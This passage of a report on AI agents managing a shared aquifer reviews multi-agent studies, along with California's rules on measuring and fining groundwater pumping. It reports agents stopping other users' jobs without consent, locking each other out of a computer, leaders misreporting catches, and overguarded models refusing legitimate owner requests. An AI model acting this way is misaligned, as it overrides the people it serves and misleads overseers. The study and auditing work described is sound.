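*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim. Four candidates with different attitudes, from altruistic to competitive, each propose a plan, and the other agents vote. The winner's plan guides the next harvest, but the agents don't have to follow it. At first, only the leader sees the true catches and may misreport them, but the other agents get the figures in later rounds.

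Elected leadership raised the group's total harvest by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6%. Voters most often chose candidates who put the group's catch first. These results are encouraging, but each voter had one vote and wanted roughly the same thing. In a water district that counts votes by land value, the company might elect its own agent.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let agents vote on a shared rule and give up some of their own reward to punish each other. Unlike agents in GovSim, these agents aren't told how their actions affect their rewards and must work it out from what happens to them and to others, which puts them closer to the position of a farmer who can't see the aquifer. In a test with simple programmed agents rather than language models, cooperation faded after the researchers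 switched off punishment.

### Which of Ostrom's conditions the games contain

Ostrom found that lasting groups of users usually had several institutions working together. The simulated groups have only some of them.

| Game | Can users change the rules? | Who sees each user's take? | Penalties | Ways to settle disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim | They can agree limits, but nothing binds them | Everyone | Criticism | Talk |
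| Electricity reserve | No | Nobody | None | None |
| Hundreds of agents | No | Nobody | None | None |
| Boss or king | No | The boss or king | None | None |
| Servers and roads | No | Nobody | None | None |
| Agents' own laws | Yes, by majority vote | The software that applies the laws | Whatever the laws say | Debate before a vote |
| Elected leaders | They choose a leader's plan, which is not binding | The leader, then everyone | Criticism and loss of office | Talk |
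| Hidden rewards | Yes, by vote | A few other agents | Fines by other agents | None |

All the games have clear boundaries, because the researchers decide who takes part. Agents can adapt their limits to local conditions only where they can talk or vote. No outside authority challenges the agents' right to organise or supports them. No game has nested layers of government, and agents could set up graduated penalties only through their own laws.

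In the games without talk, rules or penalties, teams have almost none of Ostrom's conditions, so their failures are not evidence against teams that work under a firm pumping limit. The games that add institutions are more encouraging, but each adds only one or two, and law-making helped little when there was not enough for everyone.

The games' clear boundaries also leave out people who are affected but have no say. Every party that can lose has an agent or makes its own choices. None of the games includes, for example, a household that has no agent to represent it and whose well fails because of the others' decisions.

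### Loyalty to one person among others

A user's agent would have to bargain as well as pump, and it could also fail its user when bargaining. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) is about an agent that acts for one person while talking to someone whose interests may differ. For example, the agent might sell a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 but would secretly accept $12,000. A disloyal agent might reveal that minimum, give in to pressure or hint that the owner is in a hurry. An agent can also be so guarded that it refuses the owner's own requests, such as a request to summarise their notes.

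The researchers tested 13 models on 36 such tasks, each with three sets of instructions. Nine models failed in less than 20% of cases, three failed in more than half, and one fell in between. The three worst models leaked very little. They mostly failed by refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67% of cases, compared with 14% for the nine better models. On a new set of tasks, the better models refused less often but leaked in 18% of cases.

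Li and Shi tried to improve both results with seven written rules and with further training. Each method made one kind of failure less common but the other more common, and none of the models they tested did very well on both. They think this trade-off may last, though they tested only a few methods.

In a water market, either failure could be expensive. Suppose the company wants to buy 15,000 acre-feet from the farms and would pay up to $400 an acre-foot, but the farms would accept $250. If the company's agent reveals the $400 limit, the company could pay up to $2.25 million more than necessary. If the agent is too guarded, it might withhold meter readings that the company told it to send to the groundwater agency.

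The benchmark counts keeping an owner's secrets as a success. In a basin, neighbours need to know some of those secrets, such as how much water the owner really pumps. So a very loyal agent could make a shared aquifer harder to manage, unless the law specifies what every user's agent must disclose.

### From small games to a basin

The exact percentages in these studies would not carry over to a basin. Many of the experiments used small, cheap models and only a few runs of each kind, and most groups contained copies of one model. Small changes in wording, such as the warning to commuters, also had large effects. None of the studies compares a team of agents with a single agent that serves all the same users, although other researchers have made that comparison. The finding most likely to carry over is that testing an agent alone can miss the harm that many such agents do together.

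A basin also responds far more slowly than a simulated lake. In the example basin, the overdraft lowers the water table of the 50,000-acre aquifer by about six feet a year, a drop that a wet winter could hide for a while. The electricity agents gave too little weight to losses only a few rounds away, so a decline over decades may be even easier for an agent to ignore. But slow decline also leaves time to negotiate. Users of the West Basin took nine years to reach a working agreement and still had water to share.

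A groundwater basin is less likely to collapse completely than GovSim's lake, because rain and snow keep refilling an aquifer even when little water is left, whereas fish can't recover once the lake is empty. But the damage in a basin is less evenly shared. When the lake collapses, every agent loses its catch in the same month. In a basin, the users who pump most usually run out last, so their agents, which have the most power to stop the decline, would be the last affected by it.

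Courts could make a team work better. An agent in GovSim that ignores an agreement faces nothing worse than complaints, whereas a judge forced Hawthorne to respect the West Basin settlement. But that case took 18 years, and an irrigation agent makes decisions every day. Courts can also encourage overuse, as they did when heavy pumping helped users build up a water right. These games don't test whether a loyal agent would take more to build up a right, because in all of them taking more today earns no right to take more tomorrow.

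## Having one AI agent serve every user

A *coordinator* is a single agent that serves every user of a shared resource. In the example basin, it would hear from the orchard company, the small farms and the town, then decide how much each may pump. Unlike any agent in a team, a coordinator can see the whole basin, but whoever writes its instructions gains power over everyone's water.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave the same requests to a single coordinator, to a team of agents that could message each other, and to a team of agents that could not. They tested up to five recent models on 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a queue for software fixes, a clinic's calendar and group bookings. On average, the coordinator did better than the teams in all four settings.

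### A shared computing budget

In the first setting, four to 16 people share one night's budget for running AI models, and the budget is too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four people have jobs that need 288 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), but the budget is 100 million. Nadia says her results go to executives on Monday, while Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. The agents have only messages like these to judge which jobs matter most. Paliskara and colleagues gave each job a value and scored each run by the total value of the finished jobs, as a percentage of the best possible total.

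| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team with messages | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

The share of agents that ever tried to change a job fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of 16 for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. Larger teams' lower scores were also associated with later starts and especially with tokens spent on jobs that never finished. Ten farms sharing a basin could waste water in the same way if each irrigated a crop until July and none had enough left to bring it to harvest.

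The models also differed in how they treated other users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without asking or telling them 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. (Another AI model judged whether the owner had consented, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones.) Runs in which an agent stopped another user's job without consent usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good group score can hide this behavior. Opus 5 teams also spread the results more evenly across users than Sonnet 5 or GPT teams did.

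### Software fixes, patients and dinners

In the second setting, four users each want a software fix released before a deadline, but there is too little time to test every fix. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 coordinators released 92% and 93% of the best possible value, compared with 81% and 78% for teams of the same models. The coordinators almost always released a more valuable fix before a less valuable one, while the teams did so for less than half of the pairs of fixes they released.

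The clinic is fully booked, so to fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to rebook someone else's routine appointment. In the team version, each of the 17 to 52 callers has an agent. In half the scenarios, each patient gives all the relevant facts in one call, while in the other half the facts are spread across several calls. For example, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin phones about his next routine test, and his daughter mentions in a separate call that a dentist has put him on an antibiotic. Together, these facts mean he needs a blood test that day.

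| Model | Coordinator, facts in one call | Team, facts in one call | Coordinator, facts scattered | Team, facts scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |

The figures measure how often the clinic saw the urgent patient in time and also rebooked the patient who had to move. Missing information explains only part of the gap. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent had all of those facts by the end of the morning. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Messages didn't help much. With four of the five models, silent teams, which could still read shared notes about patients, did at least as well as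 teams that could talk.

In the last setting, a group orders dinner or books lodging together, and one member makes a special request. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease asks for two plain side dishes so that the rest of the budget can feed his colleagues. The coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94% of completed team runs, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of them.

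### Teams with clear rules

Paliskara and colleagues then tried to repair the teams. In the clinic, they told every agent to find a same-day appointment for anyone who needed one, to act on facts that came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. In the software queue, they gave every agent the release manager's priority order and added a lead agent that dropped the last fix on the list.

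| Setting | Model | Team | Team with the remedy | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 95% | 84% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 65% | 92% | 74% |
| Software queue | Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 97% | 92% |
| Software queue | Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 97% | 93% |

Some teams sharing the computing budget had a lead with no jobs of its own. In some runs only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Both kinds of lead raised the score at every team size. When the lead had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but teams of 16 still did not.

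Letting only the team's lead place the order made almost no difference to the group bookings. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 bookings, the team honoured the request in 47% of cases with this restriction and 46% with no changes. Blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages raised the rate to 73%. For Sonnet 5, the same block raised the rate from 30% to 62%.

These comparisons favor the teams, because the coordinator got none of the new rules. The lead for the computing budget was told to put tokens where they would do the most good rather than aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended "Do your best for everyone". A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have won again. The clinic scenarios favor the coordinator, since the researchers screened them to ensure that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed 80% of the time.

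In the software queue, the priority rule seems to have mattered more than the lead. In the hardest scenario, adding a lead without guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. Telling the agents the order of priority, without a lead, raised the score to 97%. Sonnet 5 agents reached only 67% that way, and needed a further instruction to drop the last fix before they reached 95%. The researchers ran these versions only four or five times per scenario.

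### What the scores take for granted

A release manager set the order of priority, and nobody in the experiment could challenge the manager. The researchers set the job values for the computing budget, and they accept that the exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary. By those values, the coordinator beat the talking team in 102 of 122 comparisons, each covering one model and one scenario. When the researchers rescored the runs with 1,000 other sets of values, the number of wins barely changed. But every set kept the jobs in the same order of importance, and people who share a basin disagree about what that order should be.

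In the example basin, ranking outcomes by a different measure can reverse the result. A coordinator that maximises the dollar value of the water produces $33 million a year. A team of three agents that bargains and agrees on proportional cuts produces $27.5 million, or 83% of the optimum. If both are instead scored by the share of demand met for the worst-off user, the team scores 100%, because it meets two thirds of every user's demand, which is the best possible result. The coordinator scores zero because it gives the farms no water.

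The people in these scenarios were also unusually candid. Rosa volunteered that her job could wait, whereas a pumper who says the same may lose water for good. *Worse Together* is good evidence that separate agents carry out agreed priorities badly unless someone gives them clear rules, but it doesn't test whether a coordinator would find fair priorities or get honest answers from people with a reason to exaggerate.

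### How well one model serves several people

A coordinator also has to keep its users distinct in its reasoning. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on three tasks that require this. They note that developers mostly train language models on conversations with one user, whose wishes the model learns to satisfy.

In one task, several employees give a model instructions that may conflict. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks for help continuing it. Each person has a level of authority, and the model must choose which instructions to follow and then carry them out. The best models chose almost perfectly, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 97 out of 100, but GPT-5.2 scored 57. Conflict also made models worse at carrying out the instructions. GPT-5.6-sol carried them out correctly 94% of the time when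 the requests were compatible and 87% when they conflicted.

Another task puts the model in charge of confidential data, such as salaries, that only some users may see. Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6-sol leaked almost nothing but scored only 60 for helping users who were allowed to see the data. A coordinator in a basin would also have to protect confidential data while still helping its users, because it might know the highest price the company would pay for water and the lowest price the farms would accept.

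The hardest task was arranging a meeting among people with different calendars. Even the best model, GLM-5.3, failed in a fifth of cases. To find out why, Yang and colleagues gave four older models the same calendars but had one organiser speak for everyone. Their success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Much of the difficulty therefore came from dealing with several people rather than from the scheduling itself.

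As in *Worse Together*, the researchers fixed whose wishes came first. They tested whether a model follows a stated order of priority, but did not address how it should weigh users without one. When the instructions gave a junior employee the highest authority, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became 6.7 points less accurate, apparently because it gave some weight to job titles. In a basin, a coordinator that did the same could favour a district's general manager over a tenant farmer even where the rules put the tenant first. Yang and colleagues recommend basing authority on explicit policy and letting users contest the agent's decisions.

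### The case for a coordinator

The best argument for a coordinator is that it can combine facts that separate agents fail to share. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups built on other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The West Basin's pumpers had the same problem of unshared facts before the joint study of their basin.

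One objection to a single coordinator is that it knows only what people tell it. All the information in Anthropic's test was true, but the company in the example basin could report false figures to a coordinator as easily as to a team. Mythos 5's high score also suggests that better models may close much of the gap.

A coordinator also saves effort. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents working together did much worse than one agent with the same total workload. When 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* were run once in every arrangement with Opus 5, the teams whose agents talked to each other used about 3.4 billion of the roughly 5.4 billion tokens. Separate agents may even sabotage each other's work. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. They soon began doing things like locking each other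 out of the computer, although 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But in Anthropic's tests where all the agents shared a goal, teams found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

A coordinator also makes it clear which agent is supposed to look after the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a manager and eight coders built the program than when a single agent did. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only about one point. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole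 program was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close this gap. The best results came from naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and having the manager write down the safety requirements. That supports making one agent responsible for the aquifer, but the same agent doesn't also have to serve every user. A program can't be voted out or pay for a dry well, so legal responsibility would stay with the groundwater agency that uses it.

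### The case against a coordinator

Whoever controls the coordinator can take water from everyone at once. If the company controls the basin's board, it can cut off the small farms' water by changing one sentence in the instructions. The experiments with the computing budget show how little the wording has to change, since "do your best for everyone" and an order not to aim for equal shares imply very different divisions.

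Giving each user an agent doesn't remove this danger, because the company's deep wells let it outlast its neighbours whatever their agents do. Limits that the board can't alter would protect the farms under either arrangement. But if the farms have their own agent, it can at least notice the change and warn them.

A coordinator is also a single point of failure. If it misreads one sensor, it could set the wrong limit for a whole basin. Using several agents protects against this only if they differ, and copies of one model often act alike. In an experiment at Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model independently gave their work the same name. In another, agents competing for a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117. A coordinator is easier to test than a crowd of similar agents, and easier to switch off if users have fixed pumping limits to fall back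 on.

The most serious objection is that nobody argues on behalf of the weaker users. A coordinator takes requests from the company's engineers and a tenant farmer in the same conversation, and Yang and colleagues suspect that models may favour whoever writes most assertively. *Who Speaks for the Water?* (2026) treats this kind of inequality as part of how a basin works. Its simulation of the Longaví River basin in Chile gives the actors different amounts of influence over the discussion and different institutional weight.

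Giving each user their own agent would help only if the agents were about equally good. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. In two of the four markets, a random half of the agents ran on Haiku 4.5 and the rest on Opus 4.5, a stronger model. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, where the median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of 28 people who had a different model in each mixed market, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. If the company bought a better model than the farms could afford, the farms might lose water without knowing why.

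### An advocate for each user and a public allocator

The two arrangements can be combined. Each user has an agent that argues for that user alone, and a public agent divides the water under published rules. In the example basin, this could work as follows:

1. The board publishes the sustainable yield, the list of users and the rule for dividing the water.
2. Each user's advocate submits its figures and the evidence for them.
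3. The public agent calculates the division, and it can't finish until it has read every submission.
4. The advocates check the result, and people on the board decide any objections.

If the rule is that drinking water comes first, for example, the farms' advocate can repeat the calculation to check that the agent applied the rule correctly. It can also challenge the town's claim that all of its water is for drinking, and the farms would get more water if the challenge succeeded. The advocates would still exaggerate, but each would have a reason to check the others' claims.

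The closest test of this design is the one with the computing budget, in which each person kept an agent but only a lead could change the jobs. Teams with a lead beat those without one at every team size. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) describes a similar design for power grids, in which a mediator collects proposals from the agents of competing applications and returns compromises.

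*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents instructed to maximise their own points would voluntarily accept a mediator. Six models played four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player gains by cheating. In some runs, the agents could propose and vote on a mediator that would act for any player who chose to delegate to it, following a plan that all of them could read beforehand. Without a mediator or other aid to cooperation, the average payoff was 7% of the way from the payoff when all cheat to the payoff when all cooperate. It was 70% with a mediator and 80% with contracts that let players pay each other for cooperating.

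A selfish agent might join a mediator in the example of the ten farms that share an aquifer. Suppose the mediator promises to leave the extra water in the ground if all ten farms delegate to it, and otherwise to pump extra for each farm that did. If one farm refuses and pumps extra, the others pump extra too, and it ends up $5,000 worse off than if it had joined. But this also means that the mediator overdraws the aquifer if even one farm refuses. The West Basin's 80% threshold avoided this weakness, and a public agency can go further by binding everyone.

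Mediators also don't make up for weak advocates. With a mediator available, agents running on the older GPT-4o achieved only 24% of the possible improvement on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents achieved more than 85%. An agency that adopted the mixed design would therefore need to offer every user an advocate of similar quality and pay for the advocates of users who can't afford one.

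Someone still has to write the published rules, and a mediator that only seeks agreement may reach it at the expense of people who aren't part of the negotiation. *ProMediate* (2025), which tests AI mediators, includes a negotiation set in an invented river basin in its third year of extreme drought. Four states, an environment ministry and a basin authority negotiate over who should audit water use, what to do with unused allocations and how much water to leave in the river. One option is to ignore the environment for now. The ministry can object to that, but a household that has never heard of the groundwater agency would have no such advocate unless the agency appointed one.

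## Monitoring the water, the users and the agent

Someone has to measure the water underground and the water each user takes, and keep a record of what the agent decides. Advocates can check a public agent's arithmetic, but they can't learn from it how much their neighbours really pump or whether the aquifer is recovering.

### Why the water gives late warnings

Agencies track groundwater mainly by measuring the depth to water in monitoring wells. A pump running nearby makes the water level reading too low. Levels also fall during the irrigation season and recover in winter, so agencies usually compare readings from the same season in different years.

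The effect of pumping takes time to spread. In a uniform aquifer, a well twice as far from a pump takes four times as long to drop by the same amount. If a neighbour's well falls by a foot after three months, one twice as far from the pump falls by a foot after a year.

Surveyors track sinking land with satellite-positioning stations on the ground and radar satellites that measure the distance to the ground on repeated passes. Radar can detect changes of less than an inch across a whole valley, but it doesn't show whose pumping caused them. Clay also drains slowly, so land can keep sinking for years after the pumping that caused it, and a layer twice as thick takes about four times as long to drain. An agent that learned from each year's survey could attribute damage that began a decade ago to this year's pumping, and ignore the sinking that current pumping will cause later.

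Nobody can restore collapsed clay, so an agency that waits for the land to sink will act too late. Water levels give an earlier warning, and pumping records give the earliest.

### How to measure pumping

A totalizing flowmeter measures the total volume of water that passes through a well's outlet pipe. Under the State Water Board's *Options for Measuring Groundwater Extraction Volumes*, a meter must be accurate to within 5%. Its readings can drift as sensors age or get dirty, so a qualified person has to recalibrate it at least every five years. The orchard company in the example basin pumps 50,000 acre-feet a year, so a 5% error is 2,500 acre-feet, a tenth of what all the small farms together use.

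When Cahn compared six flowmeters, their average readings ranged from 4.8% below the group's mean to 1.7% above it. Each meter gave nearly the same reading every time, so repeating a measurement would not have exposed a meter that always read low.

A pumper without a meter can estimate the water pumped by multiplying the pump's running time by its flow rate. A pump that delivers 1,000 gallons a minute for 1,000 hours produces about 184 acre-feet. But the flow rate changes with the water table, so the State Water Board recommends measuring the flow rate every month or season.

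Electricity records are less reliable on their own, because the energy a pump uses depends on how far it lifts the water and how efficiently it runs:

Acre-feet = kilowatt-hours × efficiency / (1.024 × lift in feet)

Suppose a pump that lifts water 300 feet uses 100,000 kilowatt-hours. At 60% efficiency it has raised about 195 acre-feet, but at 50% only 163. The State Water Board may accept an estimate that combines electricity use with data on the particular pump, but not one based on electricity use alone.

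Satellite services estimate evapotranspiration, the water that passes into the air from soil and plants. Using that figure to work out how much a farmer pumped takes several steps. Suppose a farm's fields lose 350 acre-feet in a year and 50 of that came from rain, so 300 came from irrigation. If 80% of irrigation water evaporates, the farmer applied 375 acre-feet. If 100 acre-feet of that came from a canal, the farmer pumped 275. An error of 10% in the satellite figure would change the pumping estimate by 16%, to 231 or 319 acre-feet.

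Rainfall is another source of error. Land IQ (2025), a company that sells water-use estimates, reported that a rainfall model gave totals 20% higher than the company's own weather stations did in 2023. Overestimating rainfall makes pumping look lower than it was. Accuracy also varies by crop, and Johnson (2025) found that researchers had done little to verify satellite estimates for vegetables. Satellite estimates of evaporation from a farm's fields also exclude groundwater that the farm pumps for livestock or sends elsewhere.

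Meters and satellites also measure different things. Madera County's *2024 Verification Project Preliminary Results* (2025) explains that flowmeters measure the water a grower applies, but the county, in the San Joaquin Valley, bases its limits on the irrigation water that evaporates. Because some irrigation water seeps back underground, a farm that replaces flood irrigation with drip lines could cut its metered pumping a lot while the aquifer gained little. Evaporation is therefore a better guide to what the basin loses, but metered pumping better indicates how far a pump lowers the water level in a neighboring well. An agent's instructions need to specify whether its limit applies to pumping or evaporation.

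Madera County introduced its system gradually. A stakeholder group chose the satellite service IrriWatch in late 2020, and the county compared the service's figures with flowmeter readings in 2022, according to Madera County's *2022 Verification Project Results* (2023). The county ran a trial without penalties in 2021 and 2022, according to the county's *Land IQ Workshop* (2024).

Under the rules in Madera County's *What is being measured?*, growers can now choose IrriWatch, Land IQ or their own meters, but they must use the same method for all the land in one account. A grower therefore can't pick the lowest reading for each field, but can still pick the method that reads lowest for the whole farm. Growers can appeal a satellite figure. Madera County (2025) warned that they may also need to contact the county about a field left unplanted all year, because the satellite data can still show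 irrigation there unless staff set it to zero.

### Reporting to the state

Large pumpers resisted measurement for decades, according to Stanford's *As California's groundwater free-for-all ends, gauging what's left*, and until 2015 the law kept records of new wells private. California now requires most pumpers to report to the state if their basin is on probation, the first stage of state intervention when a local plan is inadequate.

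The State Water Board put the Tulare Lake and Tule subbasins on probation in 2024. According to the board's *Minimal Impact Exclusion* (2026), users of the Tulare Lake subbasin pumped about 549,000 acre-feet in the 2022 water year, when its sustainable yield was about 299,000.

Most pumpers in both subbasins must pay the state $300 per well and $20 per acre-foot each year. A farm that pumps 600 acre-feet from two wells owes $12,600. In Tulare Lake, anyone who pumps more than 500 acre-feet a year must use a meter, according to the State Water Board's *Tulare Lake Subbasin Updates* (2026). The Board prefers a reasonable estimate to no report, and it can investigate pumpers who file nothing and charge them for the cost. A court has blocked these requirements in the areas of two local agencies while it considers a lawsuit. *Kings County Farm Bureau lawsuit awaits court ruling* (Lopez, 2026) reported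 that the case was still undecided in October.

Each report gives the well's location and capacity, the volume pumped each month and what the water was for. The State Water Board's *Reporting and Fees* explains that the state posts the data online, so neighbours can look for figures that seem wrong. But the data would arrive much too slowly for an agent that sets monthly limits. The first Tulare Lake reports were due on May 1, 2026, and covered pumping as far back as July 2024.

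### The exemption for small pumpers

On April 7, 2026, the State Water Board excused most people who pump no more than 20 acre-feet a year from reporting and paying. About 44% of water users in Tulare Lake pump that little, and they account for less than 1% of use, according to the board's *Exclusion of Small Pumpers in the Tulare Lake Subbasin* (2026). The draft of its *Exclusion of Small Pumpers in the Tule Subbasin* (2026) gives figures of 49% and 1% for Tule, although these users might account for about 2% of the groundwater pumped there.

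The exemption covers about 3,000 pumpers. About 3,360 others, who pump over 98% of the groundwater, must still report, according to the State Water Board's *Delta-Mendota Subbasin exits state intervention, returns to DWR oversight*. The state therefore loses very little information about total pumping and nearly halves the number of pumpers who must report.

It also removes a charge that is highest per acre-foot for small farms. Someone pumping 20 acre-feet from one well would have paid $700, or $35 per acre-foot, whereas someone pumping 500 from one well pays $20.60 per acre-foot. Staff told the Board that many small pumpers also lack reliable internet access or face language barriers, according to the news site SJV Water's *Small pumpers excluded from state sanctions prompting backlash* (2026).

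However, a small share of the total can matter a lot in one place. Sinking land has damaged the Friant-Kern Canal, which crosses the Tule subbasin, and staff didn't know how much the small wells beside it contribute. The Board therefore kept the reporting requirement for wells within two miles of the canal. But it had already excused two local agencies' areas from most requirements in 2024, and neighbouring agencies complained that they needed pumping data from one of them to protect the canal.

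Doug Verboon, a Kings County supervisor, feared that the exemption could hide groundwater being moved out of the county. In Tulare Lake, the exemption excludes anyone who exports groundwater from the subbasin. Verboon told the Board that two agencies' areas had almost nobody who would qualify as a small pumper, though one agency's director called his comments erroneous. Staff had estimated that 562 small pumpers there might qualify, but they counted landowners whose parcels evaporated less than 20 acre-feet, and evaporation alone can't show whether an owner has a well.

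The loss of well locations matters more for an AI agent. Pumpers who don't report to the state also don't tell it where their wells are, and small wells are often the shallow ones that fail first. An agent that used only the state's data might spread pumping evenly across the reported wells and never count the household wells that went dry between them. The agency could avoid this by asking small pumpers to register each well's location and depth once, for free, without requiring them to measure what they take.

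### What penalties can deter

When the State Water Board put Tule on probation, it explained that the state can require reports during probation but can't fine anyone for pumping more than an allotment until a later stage, the interim plan. Until then, limits depend on local agencies, which can charge up to $500 for each acre-foot pumped over their limits under *Section 10732* of the California Water Code.

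Madera County's supervisors considered a starting fine of $500 but chose $100, rising by $100 a year to the maximum, SJV Water reported. Some supervisors worried that this would let the decline continue for too long. In February 2026, the Southwest Kings agency in Tulare Lake limited growers to 0.66 acre-feet per acre and set the fine at $500 from October, according to SJV Water's *Western Kings County farmers given deep groundwater cuts*. SJV Water's *Tulare water managers brace for state action on excessive groundwater pumping* (2026) reports that part of the Tule subbasin had no pumping rules in July, after a lapse in local oversight.

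If *v* is the value of an extra acre-foot, *F* the fine and *p* the chance of being caught, the fine deters an agent that weighs it against profit only when

*p* × *F* > *v*

Water is worth $400 an acre-foot to the orchard company. A $100 fine would not deter it, and a $500 fine would work only if the chance of being caught were above 80%. A $500 fine would not deter the town even if it were certain to be caught, because water is worth $1,000 an acre-foot to it. Better meters therefore make a fine more effective, but where water is worth more than the maximum fine, the agency needs a way to stop the pumping directly.

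Because water measurements contain errors, staff in Madera County (2022) suggested that the agency could at first allow some tolerance, based on how precise the measurements are. That is fair to a grower whose meter reads slightly high. But if owners could exceed their limits by 5% without a fine, an agent could plan to do so every year. For a company with a limit of 30,000 acre-feet, the extra 1,500 acre-feet would be worth $600,000. The agency could instead waive the fine but subtract the excess from the next year's limit, so that honest errors even out and a deliberate excess brings no lasting gain.

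### A record that an outsider can recompute

An AI agent needs monitoring too. The agency should keep a record detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the agent's calculation, and the record should also show what people changed and what happened afterwards. A written explanation from the agent isn't enough, because the agent could write a convincing one for almost any division of the water.

Here is one entry for the example basin, with water measured in thousands of acre-feet. The board has told its agent to maximise total value but leave every user at least half the water it uses now.

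| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Highest total dollar value of the water |
| Weights | 1 for each user, so every dollar counts equally |
| Limits | Total of 60; at least 25 for the company, 12.5 for the farms and 7.5 for the town |
| Data version | File 14: last year's metered use and each user's value of water |
| Recommendation | Company 32.5, farms 12.5, town 15 |
| Human changes | The board moved 2.5 from the company to the farms to keep young trees alive |
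| Action taken | The agency issued limits of 30, 15 and 15 |
| Outcomes | Company pumped 31, farms 14, town 15; one household well went dry |

An auditor can check the recommendation in a few lines. The town values water most, so it gets all 15. The farms value it least, so they get their minimum of 12.5, and the company gets the remaining 32.5. This allocation is worth $31.125 million. The board's change reduced the total to $30.75 million, a loss of $375,000 by the agent's measure. Without the line that records human changes, the auditor might blame the agent for that loss or praise it for saving the trees.

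The data version matters because agencies correct their figures. If someone later finds that the town's meter read high, an auditor needs the original data to check whether the agent reasoned correctly from what it had, and the corrected data to see who lost water because of the error. An agent built on a language model might also give different answers to the same question. A safer design would let the model explain the options but use a fixed program, which anyone can run again, to divide the water.

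Not everyone can check every kind of objective, though. To recompute this one, an auditor needs to know what water is worth to the company, which the company may want to keep secret. If the rule were proportional cuts, any farmer could check the result from published meter readings.

### How a good total can hide a dry well

The users in this entry pumped exactly 60,000 acre-feet between them, which matches their combined limit. But the company took 1,000 more than its limit and the farms took 1,000 less. Because they pump in different places, the water the farms left in the ground doesn't make up for the extra water the company took.

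Suppose the basin has ten monitoring wells, and the water level rose by one foot at nine and fell by nine feet at the tenth, beside the company's pumps. The average change is zero. But a household near the tenth well had only five feet of water above its pump and now has none.

The company might not even owe a fine. If the meter can be off by up to 5%, a reading of 31,000 acre-feet could mean that the company pumped less than 30,000. So a family could have no water even though the basin meets its target and nobody has clearly broken a limit.

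The record should list outcomes for each user and each place, including the largest drop in water level at any monitoring well and the number of wells that went dry. The agency should keep the record open for years, so that it can add damage from sinking land when it appears and trace that damage to the decisions that contributed to it.

### Auditing agents that answer to different people

If the company, the farms and the town each have their own agent, no single organisation holds all the records. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for this situation, with message formats and rules that agents with different principals can share. One of its aims is to let each principal independently verify what happened, who decided it and what each agent knew at the time.

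Under the protocol, an agent announces what it plans to do and which resources this will affect before it acts. Each completed change carries two fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the affected data before and after the change. Altering even one digit of the data produces a different code. Each change also carries a marker showing which earlier events the agent had taken into account. If the company's agent pumped too much after a cut, the farms could use this marker to check whether it had received the new limit. People must always be able to override the agents on designated kinds of conflict.

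Qian and colleagues describe agents that either act first and report afterwards or wait for a coordinating program to authorise each change. They recommend waiting when the agents belong to different organisations. Waiting suits groundwater, because an agency that reverses an entry in an account still can't easily put the pumped water back.

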